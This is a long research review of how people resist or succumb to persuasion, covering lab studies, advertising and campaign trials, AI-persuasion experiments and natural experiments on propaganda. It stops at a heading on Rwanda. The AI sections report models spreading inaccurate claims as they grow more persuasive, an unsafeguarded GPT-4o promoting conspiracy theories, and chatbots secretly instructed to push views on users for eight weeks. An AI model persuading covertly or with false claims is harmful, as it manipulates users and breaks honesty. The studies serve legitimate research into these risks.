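Adults often make the opposite mistake and give advice too little weight. Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, asked people questions such as when a historical event took place, showed them another person's answer and let them revise their own. In studies of this kind, people typically move about 30% of the way towards the adviser's answer. Someone who first guesses 1850 and hears 1890 would settle near 1862. If both people know about the same amount, the midpoint, 1870, would on average be closer to the truth. Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that advisers could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

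People may favour their own answer over an adviser's because they know the reasons only for their own. Trouche and colleagues tested this explanation in four experiments by secretly swapping the answers, so that participants took their own for someone else's. Participants favoured whichever answer they thought was theirs, even under time pressure, so access to reasons cannot be the whole explanation. Trouche and colleagues think people are wary because other people's interests rarely match their own, though vanity would produce the same pattern.

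These studies support Mercier's view, which he repeated to 80,000 Hours, that the stereotype of people as stubborn is closer to the truth than that of people as easily led. But discounting all advice shows only that people are reluctant to accept it, not that they can tell good advice from bad, and in this case it makes their answers worse.

### Catching liars

Adults are also bad at telling when someone is lying. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined judgements by more than 24,000 people and found an average accuracy of 54%. People believed 61% of honest statements and 53% of lies. Levine builds on this tendency to believe in his truth-default theory, which says that cues such as an obvious motive to lie or a contradiction can prompt people to start checking.

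Mercier rejected the theory in a conversation with Skeptic magazine. He argues that the lie-detection studies test the wrong skill. Liars give few reliable signs in their faces or voices, so a sensible listener would judge the plausibility of the claim and the speaker's motives and record, information that participants in these experiments mostly lack.

Good evidence supports his reply, some of it from Levine himself. J. Pete Blair, Levine and Allison Shaw (2010), in *Content in Context Improves Deception Detection Accuracy*, gave some judges background knowledge about the situation the speaker was describing. Those judges were right 75% of the time, compared with 57% for the others. Hee Sun Park and colleagues (2002), in *How People Really Detect Lies*, asked 202 students to recall a lie they had discovered. Fewer than 2% had caught it at the time from the liar's behaviour alone. Most had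 learned the truth later, from other people, physical evidence or a confession. This is reassuring for long-running relationships, but much less so for someone who hands over her savings before the evidence turns up.

### Repeated claims

Repetition poses a more serious problem for Mercier, because it affects how people judge the content of messages, which he says they check. In *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity* (1977), Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had students rate the truth of 60 plausible statements on each of three occasions, two weeks apart. The average rating of the 20 statements that appeared every time rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7 on a seven-point scale, while ratings of the others did not rise. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. It appeared for both true and false statements, so repetition made the students more inclined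 to accept statements without helping them tell true from false. Alice Dechêne and colleagues (2010) combined 51 studies in *The Truth About the Truth* and estimated the effect at roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations.

In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, Lisa Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that repetition can make a false claim seem more likely to be true even to people who know better. For example, participants who knew what a kilt is still gave a higher truth rating to the claim that a sari is the short, pleated skirt worn by Scots if they had read it before. Presumably they went by how familiar the sentence felt and did not consult what they knew. Pantazi and colleagues saw something similar in their memory test, where students more often mistook a new sentence for a false one than for a true one.

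Familiarity can be a reasonable guide to truth if most of what people hear more than once is true. The effect of repetition is also modest, and someone who moves from "definitely false" to "probably false" still disbelieves the claim. In *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth*, Nadia Brashier and colleagues (2020) found that when people judged a claim's accuracy on first reading it, repetition no longer made them more inclined to believe claims they knew to be false. People seem able to resist repetition but often don't, which is closer to Michaelian's view than to Mercier's.

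### Asch's lines

In the largest series of Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, students went against a group's wrong answer more often than they agreed with it, though textbooks often present the experiments as proof that people follow the crowd. Each of 123 male students sat in a group of actors and said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the actors all gave the same wrong answer. The students agreed with them in 37% of those rounds, while people judging alone made almost no errors. About a quarter of the students never agreed with the wrong answer, and about one in twenty always did.

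The students in Asch's experiment resisted the majority more than its reputation suggests, but those who gave in at all did so in nearly six rounds out of twelve on average, even though the right answer was easy to see. Most of them seem to have been avoiding a scene. When Asch let students write their answers privately, conformity fell by about two thirds, and a single ally in the group also reduced it sharply. Few of those who gave in told him afterwards that they had actually seen the lines as the majority described them. Asch's design, which researchers have since adapted for groups of AI agents, is therefore better evidence of what people will say in company than of what they believe. It was also a poor test of conformist learning, because the students could easily judge the lines for themselves.

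### True and false news

Many recent experiments ask people to rate real headlines, which is closer to the everyday problem. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 303 results from 67 papers, covering 194,438 people in 40 countries. Because these studies include both true and false items, they can separate discrimination from general scepticism. Pfänder and Altay used average ratings for this instead of the signal detection measures d' and c, but got similar results with those measures where they had the raw data.

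On a scale from 0 (inaccurate) to 1 (accurate), people rated false headlines 0.36 on average and true ones 0.60. The difference, 0.24, measures discrimination, or how well people told true headlines from false ones. Perfect ratings would be 0 for false headlines and 1 for true ones, so people were off by 0.36 on the false headlines and 0.40 on the true ones. The slightly larger error on true headlines is a sign of scepticism. In the full analysis, which gives more weight to larger samples, people rated true headlines 1.12 standard deviations higher than false ones and leaned towards scepticism by 0.32.

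Most individuals followed the same pattern. Among the 42,074 people with individual ratings available, 80% rated true news as more accurate than false news, and 59% leaned towards scepticism. Political loyalty made little difference to how well people told true news from false, but it did affect their scepticism. They were sceptical of news that suited the other side, by 0.58, and leaned slightly towards believing news that suited their own, by 0.20, though the second figure could be due to chance. These results only weakly support the objection that people who reject unwelcome claims must be credulous about welcome ones.

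Pfänder and Altay argue that efforts against misinformation should do more to raise trust in true news, because people encounter far more true news than false. If 95 of every 100 stories are true, a reader who rejects a tenth of the true ones and believes half of the false ones will wrongly reject nine or ten stories and wrongly believe two or three. Whether the wrong rejections matter more than the wrong beliefs depends on how much harm the false stories do.

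The main weakness is the choice of headlines. Nearly all the studies took their false news from fact-checking websites, and fact-checkers tend to pick stories that somebody already found suspicious. For three papers, researchers instead collected headlines from news outlets as they appeared and had people rate them soon afterwards. The 10,170 participants, all in the United States, were worse at telling true headlines from false ones and leaned towards believing them. That reverses the finding about scepticism, so I would not put much weight on the general claim that people are too sceptical of news. The finding that people can usually tell true headlines from false ones looks safer, at least for the kind of falsehoods that fact-checkers catch.

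Another meta-analysis, *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, covered 256,337 choices by 11,561 Americans. Older adults, Democrats and people with stronger analytical skills were better at telling true headlines from false ones, according to the Max Planck Society's *Educated but easily fooled*. Education made no clear difference. People were also more likely to call a headline true if they said they had seen it before, which is consistent with the work on repetition.

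### Stakes, strangers and time

Wrong answers have little consequence in any of these experiments. A student who misremembers what a twyrin is loses nothing, and no real prisoner served the sentences that Gilbert's participants recommended. People may filter much better when a mistake would lose them money or a friend. On the other hand, experimenters often ask people to scrutinise claims in ways they neglect to at home. Pfänder and Altay point out that asking people to rate accuracy may itself make them more discerning, and that someone scrolling through social media may be less discerning and less sceptical.

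The speakers in these experiments are usually strangers whom the participants did not choose and will not meet again. Outside the laboratory, people do much of their filtering before they receive any message, by choosing which newspapers to read and whom to spend time with. Someone who avoids unreliable outlets may never need to spot a false headline. But experiments with strangers also leave out the persuader who spends months becoming someone's friend and is then trusted as one.

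Most laboratory sessions last about an hour, and even the students in Hasher's study encountered each repeated statement only three times. A propaganda campaign may repeat a claim for years through several apparently separate sources. We can't estimate its effect by multiplying the laboratory effect by the number of repetitions, because the first few repetitions seem to add the most and because people have years to discover that a source has misled them.

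## Randomised trials of advertising, campaigns and AI persuaders

Field trials avoid some limits of laboratory work because they can run for months and use real campaign messages and advertisements. Researchers choose at random who receives a message, so any difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce comes from the message. Mass messages have had very small effects in most of these trials. Conversations with AI models have had much larger effects. This raises the question of whether people resist mass persuasion because they filter it or because they hardly pay attention to it.

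### One-way messages

For *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact in American general elections and ran nine more. In both sets, the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. According to a summary in Mother Jones, advertising a few months before an election did sway voters, but the effect had worn off by election day.

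Some campaigns do better by first finding out who can be persuaded. In a brief on their research, Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe how the canvassing organisation Working America ran early experiments to find the voters who responded. In one state, using the results to decide whom to visit produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than relying on polls, experience and intuition.

These experiments measure the effect of one more contact. The comparison group saw the same news coverage and advertisements from both sides, and nearly everyone knew each candidate's party. So an average effect of zero for an extra visit does not mean that the whole campaign had no effect.

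Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) largely removed the problem of attention by having people watch the advertisements in a survey. Their paper, *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, reports 59 experiments with 34,000 people and 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign. Seeing an advertisement changed a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It changed voting intentions by about 0.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. *Errata*, a later note, lists eight wrong figures, none of which changes a conclusion. The effects were about equally small for each party's supporters, for attack and positive advertisements, and early and late in the campaign, so the low average probably doesn't hide large effects in opposite directions.

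Trials outside surveys have found much the same. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) tested digital advertisements that appeared more than 1.1 million times, and estimated only a small effect on the Democratic share of the vote. In *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising affects voter turnout*, Minali Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) studied a far bigger programme. The programme spent $8.9 million over eight months on social media advertisements against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five battleground states. Overall turnout did not detectably change. Turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 among people who leaned towards Trump. The 95% confidence interval for the difference (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) ran from about 0 to 1.4 points. The researchers could see whether people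 had voted but not for whom, because ballots are secret.

Working with Meta, Hunt Allcott and colleagues removed political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users for the six weeks before the 2020 US election. Among 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram, they detected no effect on political knowledge, polarisation, turnout or opinions of the candidates. Most of the presidential advertisements had targeted the party's own supporters, leaving few people to persuade. Other trials in the same project showed people posts in chronological order or cut the share of posts from like-minded sources by about a third, and neither measurably changed political attitudes. People who left Facebook for six weeks may have become slightly less likely to vote for Trump, but the result did not meet the researchers' own threshold for significance.

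Consumer advertising also has small effects. Bradley Shapiro, Günter Hitsch and Anna Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, estimated how sales of 288 brands responded to television advertising. They compared similar shoppers on either side of the borders between television markets, who see different amounts of advertising, rather than running a randomised trial. For the median brand, doubling advertising raised sales by about 1%. For more than 80% of brands, the last dollar spent on advertising lost money.

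### Why a tiny effect can still matter

Such a small effect can still be profitable because showing someone an advertisement costs so little. Suppose a company spends $10,000 to reach a million people, and only one in a thousand buys something as a result. If the company earns $20 on each sale, it gets back $20,000, twice what it spent. But if 1% of people would have bought the product anyway, a trial would need roughly 160,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Firms can therefore advertise for years without knowing whether it works, so their continued spending is poor evidence that it does.

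A small effect can decide a close election, as Coppock notes in Yale's news release, *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020). In 2020, Biden won Georgia by 11,779 votes out of about 5 million. If one voter in 800 had switched from Biden to Trump, Trump would have won, since each switch changes the margin by two votes. But both sides advertise, and their effects may largely cancel out.

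So Mercier is right that a single mass message rarely changes anyone's mind, but it is less clear that vigilance is the reason. A political advertisement may last thirty seconds, repeat what most viewers have already heard, and contain little argument for them to evaluate. A persuader who had ten minutes of someone's attention and could answer every objection would be a harder test of vigilance.

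### Ten minutes with an AI model

Language models have made it practical to run that test on thousands of people. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had 2,190 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later.

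In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, each of which argued for a set position. Talking to GPT-4o moved people about 10 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, while reading a 200-word message by the same model moved them about 7. The gap was slightly larger for GPT-4.5. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and smaller study, found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, so the benefit of conversation may depend on how much the model says.

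*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports similar trials during three national elections. The table shows how much more likely people were to say they would vote for a candidate when the model they talked to had argued for that candidate rather than for the opponent.

| Election | Candidate | Effect (percentage points) | 95% interval |
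|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Kamala Harris | 3.1 | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| United States, 2024 | Donald Trump | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Canada, 2025 | Mark Carney | 8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Canada, 2025 | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Poland, 2025 | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Poland, 2025 | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |

Each figure compares two groups that models had pushed in opposite directions, so it overstates the effect of one conversation compared with none. The effects were smallest in the United States, perhaps because voters there had already heard so much about both candidates.

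*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models were more persuasive than skilled people. The human persuaders included canvassers who had held thousands of conversations and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The best could win £1,000. On British policy issues, the debaters shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the models shifted them by 4.6 points more. Among people who initially opposed the position being argued for, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to a human, depending on the kind of persuader.

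These effects fade at very different rates. Hackenburg's team contacted its participants again in September 2026, which gives the longest follow-up so far.

| Outcome | Straight afterwards | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a conspiracy theory that GPT-4 Turbo had argued against | down about 20% | about the same after two months |
| Policy views after talking to GPT-4o (2025 study) | up about 10 points | 36–42% of the effect left after one month |
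| Policy views after talking to AI models (2026 study) | up 12.9 points | up 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Policy views after talking to human persuaders (2026 study) | up 7.3 points | up 0.4 points after 5 to 10 months, possibly chance |
| Donations out of a £1 bonus after talking to an AI model (2026 study) | up 21p | no detectable effect after about 4.5 months |

Reductions in conspiracy belief may last because people remember a fact that undermines the theory and seldom hear an answer to it, whereas they keep hearing arguments on both sides of a policy. Nobody has tested this directly. The small lasting effect on policy views suggests that people were not merely telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

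The donations show that AI models can change behaviour as well as opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that a conversation with an AI model raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. But the approaches that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most, and the effect on behaviour was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Much of the effect came from getting sympathetic people to do something easy, which we would not expect a filter against false messages to prevent.

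### Good arguments or unchecked claims

Vigilance theory can be consistent with large effects from conversation. Mercier has always held that good arguments change minds, and the most persuasive models offered the most facts. But a listener can check only part of a factual argument. In the earlier example, Andy could judge for himself whether Steve's trips to New York suggested a girlfriend, but he had to take Barbara's word that Steve was making them. Someone who hears thirty claims in ten minutes may weigh them sensibly without knowing which are true. The models might therefore persuade because people recognise good arguments, or because people can't check fluent claims fast enough to filter them.

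Much of the evidence fits both readings. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. In Canada, Lin and colleagues told some models to avoid facts, and the shift towards Poilievre fell from 7.2 points to 2.5. This makes it unlikely that charm or fluency alone explains the persuasion, though the same instruction made no clear difference to voting intentions for Carney or for either Polish candidate.

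The debating contest adds experimental evidence that volume matters. When the researchers limited the models to messages about as short and slow as the debaters' own, the models' advantage over coached debaters disappeared. The restricted models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unrestricted models. Shortening messages removes more than facts, but participants' ratings of how much they learned and how strong the arguments were fell more than their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation.

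The two readings differ on how people respond to false claims. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims for 75%. If people could tell which claims were false and ignored them, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

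Worryingly, AI persuaders tend to become less accurate as they become more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, the newer of two versions of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved people by an estimated 15.9 points, and about 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% for the average combination. The false claims do not seem to have made them more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," Rand says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model that has to produce many claims will presumably run out of good ones. When the researchers told one model to invent facts, it became no more persuasive, but its share of false claims rose by only 2.5 points,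 so this was a weak test of whether falsehoods persuade.

A better test is to have the same model argue for and against the same kind of false theory. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, did this with Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and rated its likelihood at about 55 out of 100. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory (95% interval 12.2 to 15.1) and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it (10.1 to 14.1). The ordinary version was almost as persuasive in both directions. Of its checkable claims, 23% of those for the theories were false, compared with 4.5% of those against. Participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than the arguments against them.

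Then the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points when arguing against a theory, but raised it by only 4.6 when arguing in favour. The effect in favour was smaller partly because the model sometimes switched to arguing against the theory. Even when it followed instructions, arguing for the conspiracy moved belief about 3 points less than arguing against it, a difference that was only just statistically significant. People apparently respond to the strength of evidence when something else keeps false claims out of the conversation. A model can also mislead by choosing true facts that support a false conclusion, and the participants had little defence against that either.

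These participants had no firm opinion, so the new claims contradicted little that they believed. Mercier could fairly say that his theory predicts resistance mainly when claims conflict with existing beliefs. Costello's 2024 participants did believe their conspiracy theories, but the model was arguing for the truth. A more informative study would test whether a lying model can talk confident sceptics into a conspiracy theory.

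### Paying people to be right

People might also check more carefully if mistakes cost them money. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct answers to ten two-option quiz questions. Most participants chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who was paid for succeeding. The persuader argued for the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random for each question. Participants knew that the advice might be unhelpful, and they could not search the web.

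The results allow a rough estimate of two measures from signal detection theory, discrimination (d') and readiness to accept (c). People who took the quiz alone were right 70.2% of the time. If they had ignored a persuader, they would have agreed with 70.2% of the right suggestions and 29.8% of the wrong ones, so their own knowledge alone gives a d' of 1.06. The last two columns are calculated from the study's accuracy figures.

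| Persuader | Agreed with right suggestions | Agreed with wrong suggestions | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 29.8% | 1.06 | 0.00 |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 37.6% | 1.09 | −0.23 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 44.9% | 1.06 | −0.40 |

Listening to a persuader made people more willing to accept the suggested answer, but hardly changed how well they told right suggestions from wrong ones. They seem to have learned nothing new from the quality of the arguments. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, discrimination (d') fell from about 1.4 to about 1.2. These figures are averages over very different people and questions, so small differences in d' mean little. Still, if people recognise good arguments, honest persuaders should have had a clear advantage, and there is no sign of one here.

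Liu and colleagues suspect that Claude's advantage over people came partly from its confident style, because it used more words such as "completely" and "totally". But in the later contest with debaters, the models used fewer such words than the humans and still won. The number of claims looks like the better explanation for long political conversations, though sounding certain may matter more in a short quiz chat.

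### When people become suspicious

People grew warier as the quiz went on. Their agreement with Claude's wrong suggestions fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while their agreement with its right suggestions fell by only 0.5, which could be chance. After people stayed confident in a right answer while Claude argued for a wrong one, their overall agreement with Claude dropped from 73% to 61%. This is the vigilance towards the source that Sperber and colleagues describe, and it required people to already know the answer to at least one question. Oddly, agreement with human persuaders did not drop in this way after people noticed them arguing for a wrong answer.

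A warning given in advance can have a similar effect. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (September 2026), Orchinik and Rand told some participants that language models can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). Also telling them which way the model would argue had no detectable further effect. Because the warning was so obvious, its effect suggests that people who weren't warned discounted the model's claims less than they should have.

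Yet the AI in the election trials persuaded participants even though, according to Nature Asia (2025), they knew it would try. Wariness can also be misplaced. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a model argued for the consensus view among economists and was instructed not to deceive, but it was less persuasive to people who had been warned that it was politically biased. Orchinik and Rand did not test a model that was correcting a falsehood, so their warning may have made people less willing to accept anything a model says.

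Costello's team then told participants that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief in the conspiracy theory afterwards fell below its starting level. This is encouraging, but few people misled outside an experiment get a prompt, personal correction.

In the same research, people were more careful about what they would say in public. Participants in the last study wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the share who would post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points. After a model argued for the theory, that share rose by at most 9 points, even with models that raised private belief by 16 points or more, and the rise could be chance. Anyone who posts a false story risks looking foolish, so people may check a claim harder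 when their reputation depends on it. The result also fits Mercier's view that many beliefs have little effect on what people do.

### Chatbots in everyday use

In nearly all of these trials, researchers paid people to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) partly removed that condition in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot, paid 3,160 American voters to use it for whatever they liked, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some people's chatbots had secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. At the end, another group had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

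The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations (95% interval 0.00 to 0.07), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41). In a vote on a proposed payment of $1,500 a month, these effects would change support by about 1 and 21 percentage points. If we count stated support as a vote, the open conversation therefore had a persuasion rate of at least 21%, which is far higher than is typical of advertising.

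Lack of opportunity explains part of the gap. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to bring it up. But the estimated effect on people who did encounter the argument was only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the subject encountered the argument more than twice as often as those whose habits gave it the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The hidden mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words compared with 212 in the open conversation, and usually came while the person was trying to do something else.

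The models could persuade these people. Before the main trial, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, and had it present a more positive picture of social media to half of them. This shifted views by 0.17 standard deviations, and the effect was still 0.10 three weeks later. So hidden persuasion seems to have had a weak effect more because participants gave the argument little attention than because they strongly resisted it. Advertisements rarely get sustained attention either, so the failure of mass advertising is weaker evidence that people filter persuasion well.

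Vigilance played some part. People with the altered chatbot were slightly more likely to say that it was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. Users would probably catch a company sooner if its chatbot argued harder or more often. However, participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasion. The researchers chose a topic on which few Americans have firm views, so persuasion on a more familiar issue might well have been even weaker.

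Chatbots could have more opportunities to persuade people if users start asking them about politics on their own. In the last week of September 2026, with midterm elections approaching, about 0.5% of American conversations with Anthropic's Claude concerned elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 included a request for advice on how to vote. As Velez and colleagues note, the people who start such conversations probably follow politics most closely, and their views are usually the hardest to change.

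## Natural experiments on propaganda

Trials of campaign messages mostly test the effect of adding one more message in a country where the other side can reply. Researchers can't randomly assign people to hear a dictatorship's radio station or study a racist school curriculum. Economists and political scientists instead study such propaganda through natural experiments, in which an accident exposed some people to it but not others who were otherwise much the same.

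The simplest natural experiments on propaganda use hills that block radio signals. An FM signal travels in a nearly straight line, so a village behind a ridge may receive nothing while the next village hears the station clearly. If the villages are otherwise alike, later differences in behavior should come from the broadcasts. But a ridge can also keep out roads, traders and soldiers, so researchers have to show that it affects behavior only by blocking the signal.

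| Accident | Comparison | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain or old transmitter sites | Places with good reception and similar places without it | Reception has no link with other causes of the outcome, and people who can receive the station listen to it |
| Timing of a channel's arrival | Changes over time in places with and without the channel | Both groups would have changed equally without it |
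| Position in the channel list | Areas where the channel has a low number, which attracts more viewers, and areas where it has a high one | Cable companies did not choose the numbers to suit local politics |
| School reform or a change of regime | People who went to school under different curricula | Nothing else about their birth years explains the difference |

### Partisan television

Fox News began broadcasting in October 1996, and cable companies added it town by town. *The Fox News Effect* (2007), by Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan, compared 9,256 American towns, about a fifth of which had the channel by 2000. Between the presidential elections of 1996 and 2000, the Republican vote share grew by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in the towns with Fox News. This implies a persuasion rate of 3% to 28%, depending on how much someone must watch to count as a viewer.

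In *Bias in Cable News*, Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu (2017) estimated the effect of Fox News using its channel number, because people watch it more where the number is low. Where a low number led people to watch an extra 2.5 minutes a week on average, the Republican vote share was 0.3 points higher. They then modelled who watches which channel and how viewers' opinions change. The model implies that without Fox News, the Republican share would have been about 0.5 points lower in 2000 and 6.3 points lower in 2008. The 2008 figure depends heavily on the model, but it suggests that years of viewing can have far more effect than a single advertisement.

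The effect extends to people with firm opinions. In *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla paid a random group of regular Fox News viewers $15 an hour to watch its rival CNN for up to seven hours a week in September 2020. Their factual beliefs and some of their attitudes moved away from the Fox News line, though the changes faded once most of them returned to their old viewing habits.

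A Russian television channel that opposed the government had a larger effect. Before the parliamentary election of December 1999, NTV was the only national channel independent of the state, and about three quarters of the population could receive it. *Media and Political Persuasion*, by Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya (2011), compared areas that had NTV with similar areas that did not. NTV reduced the governing party's vote by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 and lowered turnout by 3.8. The comparison assumes that which areas received NTV, often through transmitters built for an older educational channel, was unrelated to local politics. In the 1995 election, when few of the areas that later had NTV could receive it, the two groups' votes had not differed in this way.

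The governing party was only a few months old in December 1999, so voters had little experience of it to check the broadcasts against. This may explain why NTV had a much larger effect than Fox News did in 2000.

### Hitler's speeches, Nazi radio and Nazi schools

Hitler made 455 public appearances between March 1927, when Bavaria lifted its ban on his public speaking, and the election of March 1933, to crowds totaling at least 4.5 million. His party's share of the vote rose from less than 3% in 1928 to more than 37% in July 1932. Many historians have inferred that the speeches won votes. Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, checked whether the party gained more in the places where he spoke.

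For his speeches, Hitler's staff favoured places with large populations and, once he began to fly in 1932, nearby airfields. Selb and Munzert therefore estimated each area's chance of a visit and paired visited areas with unvisited ones that had almost the same chance. They left out unvisited areas close to a speech, since people there might have travelled to hear it. They compared how the vote changed between elections in the visited and unvisited areas. This assumes that the vote in paired areas would have changed equally without a visit. Where earlier results allowed a check, the vote had been changing similarly in the two groups.

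Most of the estimated effects of Hitler's speeches were within one percentage point of zero. The clear exception was the second round of the presidential election in April 1932. An emergency decree had cut the campaign to six days, the incumbent, Paul von Hindenburg, took no part in it, and Hitler flew to 21 meetings. His visits won some votes, but not nearly enough to change the result. The effect of an early round of speeches in 1930 looks more like intimidation than persuasion. Turnout fell by 2.4 points where he had appeared, which hurt the Communists most, and the Nazi vote did not change.

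Like those from the American canvassing trials, these estimates measure only the extra effect of a visit, so they would miss an effect that reached the whole country equally. Selb and Munzert think any such nationwide effect was limited, because the press was fragmented and the public media were mostly hostile to Hitler.

In *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) compared areas with stronger and weaker radio signals. While the democratic government controlled the news, Nazi support grew more slowly in areas with access to radio. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and began pro-Nazi broadcasts. By the 5 March election, five weeks later, the effect of radio had reversed. The broadcasts later helped the party recruit members. Once the dictatorship was secure, they led more people to denounce Jews to the authorities and to write antisemitic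 letters to the newspaper *Der Stürmer*.

But radio increased hostile acts most in places with a long history of antisemitism, and reduced them in places with little. Listeners who had never shared the hatred may have found the broadcasts repellent or lost trust in the station. This is some of the best evidence for Mercier's view that people judge a message against what they already believe.

Children reacted differently. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) used surveys from 1996 and 2006 of 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities. It classified people as committed antisemites if they gave extreme answers to all three questions specifically about Jews, such as whether Jews have too much influence in the world. About 4% of Germans met this definition. Among those born in the 1930s, who were between 6 and 15 when the war ended, about 10% did,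 more than double the share among people born in the decade before or after.

The comparison assumes that nothing else about a 1930s childhood had this effect, though these children also lived through bombing and defeat. To help separate the explanations, Voigtländer and Voth used local votes for antisemitic parties between 1890 and 1912 to measure earlier prejudice. Their estimates imply that being born in the 1930s raised the chance of being a committed antisemite by 4.3 percentage points in districts where those parties had won no votes, and by 8.3 points where they had averaged 10% of the vote. We would expect teaching to have more effect in districts that had voted for antisemites forty years earlier, but there is no obvious reason why bombing would.

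So prejudice nearly doubled the effect, but there was still an effect without it. The lower figure may be too high, because Voigtländer and Voth counted districts where no antisemitic party stood as having no antisemitic votes. Such districts are unlikely to account for all of it, though.

Men born in the 1920s are an exception, as they were no more likely than others to be extreme antisemites. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that many of the most fanatical had volunteered for the Waffen-SS, the Nazi party's own combat force, and died. Women of the same age did show a rise, which is consistent with this explanation. The number of radios, cinema seats and party members in a town did not predict how much antisemitism rose, so Voigtländer and Voth think that schools and youth organisations caused most of the rise. They infer this by elimination, because every town had Nazi schools and there were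 no towns without them for comparison.

### Radio and killing in Rwanda

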